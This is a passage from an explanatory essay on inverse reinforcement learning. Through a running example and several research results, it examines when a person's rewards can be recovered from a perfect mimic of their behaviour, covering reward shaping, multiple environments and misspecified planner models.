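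If this account is roughly right, there is something to recover, but it takes the form of concepts rather than a number for each outcome. Ada's idea of health would be a real part of her that shapes some of her choices, but it would have no fixed weight relative to the taste of cake. A language model trained on human writing might learn similar concepts. However, the account is a hypothesis about how the brain works, and it doesn't specify which concept an assistant should favor when two conflict.

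Another argument is that values are real but behaviour doesn't reveal all of them. A person could have two desires but, because of a fault in how her desires lead to action, only one ever affects what she does or says. Someone else with only that one desire could answer every question and make every choice the same way. Real people come close to this when they hide a desire, sometimes even from themselves. If such a pair is possible, two people with different values can have the same policy, so the difficulty of interpreting a policy is not the only obstacle to recovering values from it.

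A sceptic will ask what makes the silent wish a wish, and how a brain scan could reveal it without some test of what the woman would do if the wiring worked. This question shows that "the same behaviour" is ambiguous. If it includes what each woman would do after a surgeon repaired the fault, the women differ and are no longer perfect twins. The argument then shows only that ordinary observation misses some values. Showing more would require an example of a desire that no intervention could bring out. The best candidates are differences in inner experience, but people disagree about how to detect or even define them.

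The weaker version is enough to matter in practice, because developers train mimics on what people do and write, and nobody has data on what those people would do with their inhibitions surgically removed. A mimic of Ada would also be a kind of twin to her, so an engineer who found something inside it that functioned as a desire for fruit would still need evidence from Ada herself that she shares it.

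## What a perfect copy fixes when the way of planning is known

Suppose Ada does have a stable reward function, and her sister knows exactly how she turns it into choices. Her sister knows that Ada is Boltzmann-rational, how random her choices are (her temperature) and how much she discounts the future. She also has a perfect mimic, which gives her the exact probability of any choice Ada might make. Knowing how Ada plans rules out Mindermann and Armstrong's degenerate pairs, because each of them needs a different planner. Ada's behaviour in one environment is still compatible with many different reward functions, although her behaviour in two environments usually narrows them down to almost one.

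### Rewards that lead to the same choices

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. As with Ada's desserts, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change her choices, provided she can't end the series of choices early. An assistant picking among her options doesn't need to know this constant, although without it nobody can tell whether her evenings are good or only the least bad of her options. The sister knows Ada's temperature, so she can determine the scale of Ada's rewards.

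*Potential shaping* is a less obvious change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it as a way to help programs learn. Engineers often add small rewards for progress on a long task, and these can backfire. If a program earns a point for each step towards a goal and loses nothing for stepping back, it may do best by walking to and fro. To prevent this, an engineer can give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

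γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. Every plan that starts from the same state therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best plan remains the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, apart from positive scaling, any other change to the rewards may change which policy is best in some environment.

Imagine that Ada's flat has a warm room, A, and a cold room, B, with a door between them. Every hour she either stays where she is or goes through the door. Staying in A gives her a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Now let A have a potential of 0 and B a potential of 10. The values below assume that she acts optimally in all later hours:

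| Action | True reward | Shaped reward | True value | Shaped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −1 | 8.1 | −1.9 |
| Return from B to A | 0 | −10 | 9 | −1 |

Under either reward, staying in A is worth 1.9 more than leaving, and returning from B is worth 0.9 more than staying there. The shaped reward gives 9 for walking out of the warm room, but a round trip gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, as it does under the true reward. A Boltzmann-rational Ada would also choose each action with the same probability under both rewards.

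### The locked door

Now suppose somebody locks the door, so that trying to leave A keeps Ada in A. Under the true reward, pushing at the door forever is worth 0 and staying put is worth 10. Under the shaped reward, staying put is still worth 10, but each push earns 9, for a total of 90, so an assistant that planned with this reward would have Ada push at the locked door forever.

The 9 was offset by the 10 that Ada later lost when she left B. With the door locked, she gets the 9 every hour and never loses the 10.

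The mistake arises because the reward has only one number for each state and action. If it could also depend on where the action leads, "push and remain in A" would have its own entry, and the shaping formula would correctly add 0 to it. But while the door worked, nobody pushed it and remained in A, so Ada's behaviour doesn't constrain that entry. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that if rewards can depend on the next state, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any expected value for actions whose outcomes have changed.

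A smaller change to the door can cause the same problem. Suppose the door used to stick half the time. A reward of 100 for getting through and −100 for failing then averages 0, the same as a reward of 0 for both, so we can't tell the two rewards apart from Ada's choices. Once a carpenter repairs the door, going through is worth 100 under the first reward and 0 under the second.

Researchers often select one reward by convention, as the earlier example did by setting the reward for fruit to 0. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two such normalisations, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. In the flat, suppose the convention is that staying put is worth 0 in either room. The reward that fits Ada's behaviour is then −10 for leaving A and 9 for returning to it. This reward predicts her behaviour perfectly while the door works. But if the door no longer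 opened from B's side, an assistant using this reward would leave the warm room and push at the door from the cold side for 9 an hour. It would value this plan at −10 + 0.9 × 90 = 71, against 0 for staying in A, while Ada would lose the whole 10. The convention doesn't affect predictions in the original flat, but once the lock changes, it amounts to a claim about what Ada likes.

### All the rewards that fit one policy

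*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) identifies all the rewards that fit an observed policy when the planner is Boltzmann-rational in the soft sense used earlier. The earlier formula for rewards left the soft value V of each state undetermined. The paper proves that V can be chosen freely, and that for each choice exactly one reward produces both that V and the observed policy.

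Counting makes this plausible. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers in the reward undetermined, one for each state. In Ada's flat there are four rewards and two independent probabilities, so two numbers are undetermined. One is the harmless constant, and the other is the potential of B relative to A.

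The proof, in the supplement to *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, has to show that the V one chooses really is the value function for the resulting reward. Let g(s) be the difference between the real soft value and the chosen one, divided by the temperature. Substituting the reward into the definition of soft value gives

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a | s) × exp(γ × expected g of the next state)

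where the sum runs over the actions. Consider the state where g is lowest. The right-hand side is an average of terms, none of which is smaller than exp(γ × lowest g). So the lowest g is at least γ times itself, and since γ is less than 1, it can't be negative. The same reasoning at the state where g is highest shows that it can't be positive. Therefore g is 0 everywhere, and the chosen V is correct.

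Economists had a similar result by 2002, which Cao and colleagues credit to Magnac and Thesmar. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the description to continuous states and actions. It adds that rewards can vary freely in situations the person never reaches.

Ada's rewards would be harder to infer if she planned perfectly. She would always stay in A and always return from B, and any reward below 1.9 for leaving A would produce the same behavior. Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy is generally compatible with a wider set of rewards than a Boltzmann-rational one. If Ada sometimes makes the worse choice, an observer can infer how much worse it is for her from how often she makes it, but only if the observer knows the rule that produces her mistakes.

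### Observing Ada with the door open and locked

The locked door also gives the sister a way to find the right reward. Let Ada's temperature be 1. With the door open, her true rewards make her stay in A 84.4 per cent of the time and return from B 66.5 per cent of the time. With the door locked from A's side, she stays put in A 73.1 per cent of the time and pushes at the door otherwise. The sister can work out the rewards from these three percentages:

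1. With the door locked, both actions leave Ada in A, so her future is the same either way. Her log-odds of staying, log(0.731/0.269) = 1.00, must equal the reward for staying minus the reward for pushing.
2. With the door open, her log-odds of staying are 1.69. The additional 0.69 comes from the future, so it equals 0.9 × (V(A) − V(B)). Being in A is therefore worth 0.76 more than being in B.
3. Putting this difference into the formula for rewards gives all four, up to a constant. Staying in A is worth 1 more than each of the other three actions, which are equally good.

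The shaped reward from the table fits Ada's behaviour with the open door just as well, but it predicts that she will push at the locked door more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Seeing her stay put for a single hour would almost rule it out.

Cao and colleagues prove that this works for any two environments that are *value-distinguishing*. The reward formula must hold in each environment, with a separate set of values V for each. Setting the two expressions equal removes the unknown reward and leaves a system of linear equations in the two sets of values. Any two solutions differ by functions w and w̃ that satisfy

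w(s) − γ × (expected w of the next state) = w̃(s) − γ̃ × (expected w̃ of the next state)

for every state and action, where the left side uses the first environment and the right side uses the second. Constant functions always satisfy this. The environments are value-distinguishing if every solution has at least one constant function, because the sister then knows one set of values up to a constant, and the reward follows. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the exceptions in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping a reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same altered reward.

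*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this definition into a test that a computer can run. The researchers arrange the coefficients of the equations in a matrix and check whether its rank, the number of independent equations, is one less than twice the number of states. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states, the rank was the required 35 every time. They also recovered the reward on a grid of 100 squares, where the two environments differed only in how often the agent's moves didn't go as intended.

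The second set of observations can also come from someone with the same rewards and a different discount factor. Rolland and colleagues show that this works if the available actions lead to different enough places, as they do in Ada's flat. For real people, though, the observer would need independent reasons to believe that a patient person and an impatient one want the same things.

One environment may be enough if the person's choices have a known end. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study environments where each action has only one possible result. They first recover the total reward of each complete run, relative to other runs from the same start. If the possible runs are varied enough, these totals determine the reward for each step. Suppose Ada is about to move out and nothing afterwards depends on which room she leaves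 from. In her last hour she has no future in the flat to plan for, so her log-odds of staying in A are 1.00, just as when the door was locked. An hour earlier they are 1.56, and the difference shows how much better it is to be in A. This assumes she wants the same things in her last hour as in any other.

The two environments also have to differ enough to produce a measurable effect. Suppose the sister can't lock the door, but can observe Ada with a door that sticks on one attempt in 100. Ada would then stay in A 84.29 per cent of the time instead of 84.37. To be reasonably sure the difference was real, the sister would have to watch nearly two million choices with each door. A perfect mimic would give her both percentages exactly, but in a real mimic an error of a tenth of a percentage point would be larger than the effect.

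### Wants that never affect a choice

Observing behaviour in more environments can't reveal everything about the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of people is enough to fully identify the reward when the state includes an *exogenous variable*, one that changes regardless of what the person does, such as the weather. Ada may love sunshine, but a bonus for every sunny hour won't change her choices if she can't make it sunnier. Kim and colleagues give an extreme case in which the next state is completely random whatever the agent does. One state can then be worth 10 more than all the others without affecting the agent's behaviour.

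This may not matter to an assistant that can't affect the weather either. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents on a 400-state grid where wind blows them off course. They never recovered the true reward. But after they observed four agents, each facing a different wind pattern, every reward that fit all four also gave the best policy under any other pattern. Similarly, an assistant could plan Ada's hours at home without knowing how she feels about sunshine. It would need to know before recommending a move to a sunnier town, because the weather would then depend on its choice.

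Limiting the kinds of reward considered can also help. In another of their simulations, a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for outside reasons. Two environments weren't enough to identify an arbitrary reward, but the researchers recovered the reward exactly once they assumed it was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and investment). An accountant could supply that list for a firm, but for a person the result would depend on whether the list included everything she cares about, which is part of what the sister hoped to find out.

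### Which uses need the missing information

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data gives the same result for the intended use. In the flat, potential shaping makes no difference to some uses but ruins others:

| Use of a reward inferred with the door open | Does unknown shaping matter? |
|---|---|
| Finding the best policy with the door open | No |
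| Predicting Ada's choices with the door open | No |
| Comparing complete plans that start in the same room | No |
| Comparing single hours | Yes |
| Planning after somebody locks the door | Yes |
| Learning what Ada enjoys | Yes |

The first row shows that a machine can outperform the person it learned from. The best policy is the same under every reward that fits, so an assistant can correct Ada's random slips in her own flat without knowing the potential. But using the reward in a new environment, or reading it to understand what the machine is doing, can require the missing information. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) similarly argues that a reward need not match a person's intentions if it only helps a program imitate them, but must if it is supposed to reveal their preferences.

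Comparing rewards for single hours is misleading because the shaped reward is 9 for leaving the warm room and only 1 for staying. Rewards for a language model's individual tokens can mislead in the same way.

Asking Ada to make such comparisons herself could remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that if a person compares short stretches of experience and answers according to the Boltzmann rule, her answers determine the reward for everything that can happen. They also determine the constant, because she can compare an hour in the cold room with no hour at all. This again depends on the randomness in her answers, since error-free answers would reveal only the order of her preferences. A good mimic could predict Ada's answers to thousands of such questions, but the sister would also have to know how Ada turns her rewards into answers.

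### Choosing the next environment

Recent research examines how to learn the most from a limited number of observations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers the ideal case, in which an observer can place the agent in any environment. The bound on the number of environments required grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. With a permitted error of one in 1,000, going from 1,000 states to a million raises this bound by only 50%.

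Real observers have fewer options, and some environments are more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds with the same features arranged differently. A reward learned in the first also works in the second, but one learned only in the second can fail in the first.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which of a fixed set of environments to observe a person in. The method first observes her in each environment, then repeatedly picks the one where her behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that remain uncertain. For example, after 1,000 hours with the door open, the sister would learn nothing new about the potential of room B from another such hour, so the method would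 pick the locked door. In experiments, it needed as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed to learn a reward that transferred equally well. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the person's temperature is known. If she plans differently than they assume, their guarantee weakens in proportion to how much reward she loses as a result.

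An observer who can't change the environment has to add an assumption about the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) looks for rewards that are mathematically simple, such as those with few non-zero entries. This would give the right answer in the flat, where the true reward has one non-zero entry and the shaped one has four. But a preference for sparse rewards would be a poor guide to the values of someone who cares a little about many things.

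### Finding a second environment for a real person

A perfect mimic in the broad sense, like Christiano's lookup table, already covers these cases. The sister doesn't have to lock the door, because she can ask the mimic what Ada would do if it were locked. So if the planner is known, the defenders of mimicry are mostly right about this question. As long as Ada's reward stays the same when her surroundings change, the mimic's answers determine that reward, except for a constant and anything her choices can't affect.

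People may not meet that last condition. Ada might mind being locked in, which would make an hour in A less valuable to her. The sister could include the lock in her description of the state and let the reward depend on it, but then "A with the door locked" would have its own potential, and the original ambiguity would return.

She can at least check for this kind of change. Observing both rooms with the door open and locked gives her four probabilities, and she needs only three to infer the unknown differences between rewards, so she can use the fourth as a test. From the rewards she inferred, she can predict that Ada will return from B 70.4 per cent of the time once the door locks behind her in A, up from 66.5 per cent. If the mimic gives a different number, either Ada's tastes have changed or the sister is wrong about how Ada plans. A match would be encouraging, though the effects of the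 two could cancel out.

Rolland and colleagues suggest using data on one person whose surroundings change while their reward stays the same. They expect to find such cases in economics and finance. For example, a new tax on share trading changes the consequences of an investor's actions without obviously changing what the investor wants. The Pittsburgh taxi drivers would be another case if a bridge closed halfway through the 12 weeks. The observer would have to know where each road now led and allow the drivers time to adjust. Otherwise, if a driver who hadn't heard about the closure drove up to the barrier, the observer would wrongly infer that the driver wanted to go there.

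The text used to train language models is less suitable. It describes people in many different circumstances, but those people also differ in their tastes, so comparing someone who lives behind a locked door with someone who doesn't can't replace observing Ada in both situations. A mimic fine-tuned on Ada's own writing would have to extrapolate to circumstances she has never faced. The sister could separate what Ada enjoys now from what she expects later only if those forecasts were accurate enough.

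## Whether biases can be learned from behaviour together with rewards

Ada's sister could work out the rewards in the flat because she already knew how Ada plans. Nobody knows this about a real person. The sister might hope to learn both Ada's biases and her rewards from the same behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem rules this out only if she assumes nothing about how Ada decides. The theorem does not show how much she has to assume, or how wrong the inferred rewards will be if her assumption is slightly wrong.

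Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Most people would say the student underestimated the work. An observer who assumes the student was impatient for short-term rewards might instead conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and an assistant with that belief might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

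### Training a planner and a reward together

Shah and colleagues represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward for each square, and returns a probability for each move. The network is modelled on value iteration, a standard method that finds the value of each state by repeatedly looking one step further ahead. Training can distort this calculation, so the network can also represent someone who is short-sighted or overconfident. A program can compute how a small change to the network or the rewards would affect the predicted moves, and adjust either until the predictions match the demonstrator's moves.

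If the program adjusts both freely, it can't tell a reward from its opposite. Shah and colleagues tried two ways around this:

- **Known rewards.** The researchers know what the demonstrator wants in some tasks. The program learns the planner from those tasks, freezes it, and then infers the rewards in the others.
- **A start near optimal planning.** The program first trains the network to copy simulated optimal agents. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrator, on the assumption that the demonstrator is not far from optimal.

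Both also require the demonstrator to plan the same way across similar tasks. Shah told Filan, the host of AXRP, that he couldn't define "the same way" formally, because a planner with a separate rule for every map is technically still one planner. In practice he relied on the fact that neural networks tend to learn simple functions.

All the demonstrators were simulated. They moved around random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a positive or negative reward, and their moves sometimes took them sideways. One demonstrator planned optimally. Two discounted the future hyperbolically, like Alice on her way past the doughnut shop, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about their moves. A noisy version of each brought the total to twelve. Each method had 8,000 of a demonstrator's policies to learn from, and in the version with known rewards, 7,000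 of these came with the rewards attached. To score a method, the researchers computed the best policy for the reward it had inferred and measured how much true reward that policy earned:

| Assumption about the planner | Share of the maximum true reward, averaged over 12 simulated demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, starting near optimal planning | 86.4% |
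| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned with neither aid | 2.6% |

Learning the planner therefore gained 7 to 10 percentage points over the usual Boltzmann assumption, but the gain varied by demonstrator. With known rewards, the program earned 98.5 per cent for a noisy hyperbolic discounter who doesn't foresee changing their mind, compared with 77.3 per cent under the Boltzmann assumption. For the noisy overconfident demonstrator, it earned 79.2 per cent, slightly less than the 84.1 per cent under the Boltzmann assumption.

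Using the network lowered the score by about as much as learning raised it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation, the score for the optimal demonstrator was 98.1 per cent, compared with 87 to 89 per cent under the two learning methods. The exact calculation assumed near-optimal planning, yet it scored at least 87 per cent for all five biased demonstrators without noise. Its average was 71.9 per cent because it did badly with some of the noisy demonstrators, scoring 8.7 per cent for the noisy version of the optimal one.

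So noise caused more trouble than bias in these grids, and the scoring helps explain why. Shah told Filan that a method mostly had to find the square with the highest reward. A biased walker who takes a poor route to that square still reveals where it is. Ada's case is harder because, on the temptation account, her bias determines which dessert she ends up with.

Shah later said that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did, and that he was not at all convinced the paper would matter for aligning very capable AI. He was fairly confident that learning a reward from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work. He imagined an assistant that would plan a city by reading about cities, surveying the residents and checking its plans with the user, with inference from demonstrations making up much less than a fifth of its work.

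He also considered the version with known rewards unrealistic for people. As a partial remedy, Filan suggested a method from experimental economics, paying participants in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one, and so the experimenter would know the rewards. But this holds only for people who follow the standard theory of choice under risk, and Savage did not follow it in his first answers to the gambles about $500,000.

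### Better prediction with worse rewards

Shah and colleagues also moved the walls in the grids and tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's next moves. For the simulated optimal demonstrator, the best predictor had by far the worst reward:

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Share of the maximum true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and rewards learned with neither aid | 72.4% | 2.6% |
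| Planner and rewards learned, starting near optimal | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planner, only the rewards learned | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The demonstrator had five moves to choose from, so random guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time. Many squares have several equally good moves, and a prediction counts as wrong if it differs from the demonstrator's move, so the prediction scores partly reflect arbitrary choices. Even so, an engineer who picked the method with the best predictions would have picked a useless reward. The score of 2.6 per cent is the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the rewards hardly depended on the behaviour and that the planner accounted for nearly all of the predictions. Christiano had warned Cannell of this risk.

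Steinhardt and Evans explain how this can happen even with a sensible account of the person's goal. To adapt their example, suppose Ada spends 99 evenings revising, which she finds dull, and on the hundredth sits an exam for a job she wants. One program models her as enjoying revision and predicts that she will revise every evening, which is right 99 times out of 100. Another correctly models her as wanting the job and predicts the exam, but it overestimates how much rest she needs and wrongly predicts that she will take two evenings off, so it is right 98 times. A developer who compared their accuracy would choose the first program, which is wrong about what Ada wants. If the employer then offered to waive the exam, that program would predict that she would turn the offer down and keep revising.

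More detailed data may not favour the right account, because getting the underlying mechanism roughly right doesn't guarantee better predictions if the remaining details are wrong. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect such data to help, since someone who revises for an exam does it differently from someone who revises for fun, but they point to the history of language modelling. Models that treated text as a simple chain of words predicted the next word better than models built around trees, even though linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure.

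### When mistakes carry information

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that people who plan badly can reveal more about their rewards than people who plan perfectly, provided the observer knows exactly how they plan. A biased planner may behave differently under rewards that would all lead an optimal planner to behave the same way.

Their demonstrators were simulated too. Testing the accuracy of an inferred reward requires knowing the true one. With real people, researchers would first have to infer the true rewards from behaviour or from what people said, and they would not notice if they were wrong about the biases.

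In one of their simulations, a driver merges into traffic. There are four possible rewards, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead slips in between two cars whichever reward is true. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead does the same if speed matters little, but if it matters a great deal, swerves off the road to overtake. Chan and colleagues measured the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward. Converting the averages back into probabilities makes them easier to read:

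| Steps the simulated driver plans ahead | Average log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With four equally likely rewards, a pure guess gives 25 per cent, so the observer learned almost nothing from watching the most far-sighted driver. Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of bias at different strengths in 20 small random environments. All but one, a distorted perception of gains and losses, led to better inferences than perfect planning did at some strength. They suggest training people to be short-sighted when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though they say this would need studies with real users.

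These benefits disappear when the observer has the wrong planner. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational could give worse results than ignoring the behaviour. If Ada really wants fruit but gives in to temptation, a sister who starts with even odds between cake and fruit and ignores the record of Ada's 100 evenings has a log loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the sister applies the Boltzmann rule to the record, her log loss is about 83.

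An approximate account of the bias may be enough to avoid this. In many of the simulations, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann-rationality. Some demonstrators were short-sighted because they ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and others because they discounted the future steeply. An observer who mistook one kind of short-sightedness for the other still did better than one who assumed none.

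Steinhardt and Evans give a similar simulated example. A procrastinator has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. An observer that assumes optimal planning with some random noise is very confident after six days that the procrastinator doesn't care about the task. When the procrastinator does the task, the observer attributes all the behaviour to noise, and its beliefs return to roughly what they were at the start. An observer that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the procrastinator doesn't care.

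### How much a small error in the planner can cost

No model of a real person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a more accurate model reliably leads to more accurate inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first prove that it does not always. They measure a model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what a person does and what the model predicts for someone with the same reward. For any dataset of continuous actions, they construct an imaginary person whom the model describes almost perfectly, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

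The construction depends on the exact actions in the record. Say the record shows Ada pouring 31.4 millilitres of cream. The imaginary Ada behaves as the model predicts under nearly every reward, but under one unusual reward she is very strongly drawn to amounts extremely close to 31.4, a range so narrow that her overall behaviour barely changes. Someone who knew about this quirk would infer the unusual reward, while the model infers an ordinary one. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because her bias would have to happen to match the recorded actions.

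Their second theorem is more hopeful. It requires *strong log-concavity*, meaning roughly that the fit between rewards and behaviour has a single, clearly curved peak. If Ada already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, raising her reward for chocolate must never make her switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where c measures how sharply the peak curves. Halving the model's error then halves the bound. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where the condition fails, but they think many natural biases satisfy it.

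The theorem is less reassuring for an observer who sees only behaviour. Suppose the sister assumes that Ada is Boltzmann-rational and infers a reward gap of 1.39 for cake. If a temptation adds 0.1 to Ada's log-odds, her true gap is 1.29. The sister's model would predict 78 per cent cake from that gap instead of 80, so both the model and the inferred reward are nearly right. If the temptation adds 2, the true gap is −0.61, and the model would predict only 35 per cent from it. Both errors are large, as the theorem allows. But the divergence depends on the model's prediction at Ada's *true* reward, which the sister doesn't know. Her model predicts 80 per cent at the gap she inferred in both cases, so it appears perfect to her.

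The bounds for particular biases can also be very loose. If a person's discount factor is 0.8 and the model assumes 0.9, Hong and colleagues' formula allows a divergence of up to 20, even with only two actions and rewards no larger than 1. The temptation of 2 that reversed Ada's preference produced a divergence of only 0.42.

Their experiments gave better results than the bounds guarantee. With simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, overestimated their control or were still learning the task, the error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the error in the model. They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a single mimic on all ten players' games and treated it as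 the true human policy. They then mixed it with a near-optimal player in varying proportions to make models of increasing accuracy. The program inferred the pad's position more accurately as the model came closer to the mimic.

This is encouraging evidence from human behaviour, but the test was easy. The experimenters had set the reward themselves, as a single number, and each improved model came closer to the right answer. A researcher who refines a theory of how Ada chooses her dessert can't tell whether the refinement makes the theory more or less accurate.

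### Which errors the standard planners tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors leave the conclusion intact, rather than how large an error is. They suppose that an observer has unlimited data and assumes one of the standard planners, while the person uses another. The weaker of their two tests requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

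| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; the ranking can be wrong even with the right planner |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any planner that makes the best actions the likeliest and never rules out an action | Only a wrong temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

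Skalse repeats the results for maximum causal entropy in later work and also finds the weaker condition hard to express in an intuitive way.

The table supports the Boltzmann assumption more than its crude psychology would suggest. Shah had reached a similar view informally by 2020. He told Filan that a useful model of a person mainly has to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one. If the model does this, an observer who wants only the best policy can be wrong about almost everything else. But the condition fails for systematic mistakes, such as when temptation makes Ada more likely to choose the worse dessert.

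Inferring rewards with any of the standard planners can fail if the discount factor or the account of what actions lead to is wrong. Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily. Ada's warm and cold rooms show how a tiny error can matter. Suppose her real discount factor is 0.89 and her sister assumes 0.9. Potential shaping at 0.9 doesn't affect how well a reward fits, so the sister might end up with a reward that includes a potential of 1,000 for the cold room, B. If an assistant then plans with Ada's real discount factor, the additions no longer cancel, which leaves an extra 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every hour that ends in B. An hour spent staying in the warm room is worth only 1, so the assistant would keep Ada in the cold room.

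A preference for small rewards would exclude a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards can remove some of these failures, and in 2022 they expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct ranking. Using a measure of distance, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the planner can produce very large errors in the reward.

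Skalse and Abate also criticise the squared distance that Hong and colleagues used. Under that distance, a reward gap of 0.01 for cake is very close to a gap of −0.01, even though the best dessert changes. Gaps of 1 and 100 are far apart, although cake is the best choice in both cases. Skalse and Abate's own measure is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate look for a guarantee that holds for every reward a person might have, while Hong and colleagues show that the error stays modest for several natural biases when the unknown reward is a single number. A robot guessing where a pilot wants to land has only one such number to infer. The missing guarantee is much more worrying for a program that infers someone's values from scratch, because it has to consider a huge range of rewards.

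### What the person knew, and what the record leaves out

An observer can understand a person's biases and still misread her because of gaps in the data. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she likes walking. Someone who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it may appear to enjoy doing so. An observer who is wrong about which options a person had may also conclude that she disliked one that was unavailable to her.

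Even deciding what counts as an action can require a view about values. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, the pilot's blow may or may not be evidence of what the pilot wants. Using software to label the actions in a video settles that question before any rewards are inferred.

Long plans are also hard to infer from behaviour because most records are short. Internet companies have brief snapshots of huge numbers of people, which don't show how one person's plan unfolds. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to opinion polls that question different people each time. If support for a candidate rises by 2 points after a speech, the polls can't show whether, say, 2 per cent of voters switched to her or 6 per cent switched to her and 4 per cent switched away. Some companies follow individuals for years, but mainly online. Their logs might contain a student's evenings on Wikipedia but not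 the exam she was studying for or the internship it led to.

A perfect mimic would fix much of this. Short records stop being a problem for an observer who has the person's entire policy, a point made in an editorial note on Steinhardt and Evans's post. The observer could use the mimic to vary what the person knows and what she stands to gain, for example by asking what the student would do if she had already passed the exam, or whether the walker would still set out after hearing that the café had closed.

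Such questions don't help with Steinhardt and Evans's case of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about the harm, or convinced that he would relapse whatever he did. The theory that he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of imagined situations, so an observer with unlimited answers from a perfect mimic could still accept that theory. People who doubt it rely on what they know about addiction, which Steinhardt and Evans see no easy way to turn into a formal assumption about the planner.

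## How well current models copy people, and what rewards read out of them are worth

The perfect mimic that Ada's sister has been questioning doesn't exist. Real mimics make errors, and those errors carry over into any reward that someone infers from the mimic. Two projects give a good idea of what current mimics can do. One predicts how strangers will choose in psychology experiments, and the other simulates particular people from long interviews about their lives.

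### Predicting the next choice in an experiment

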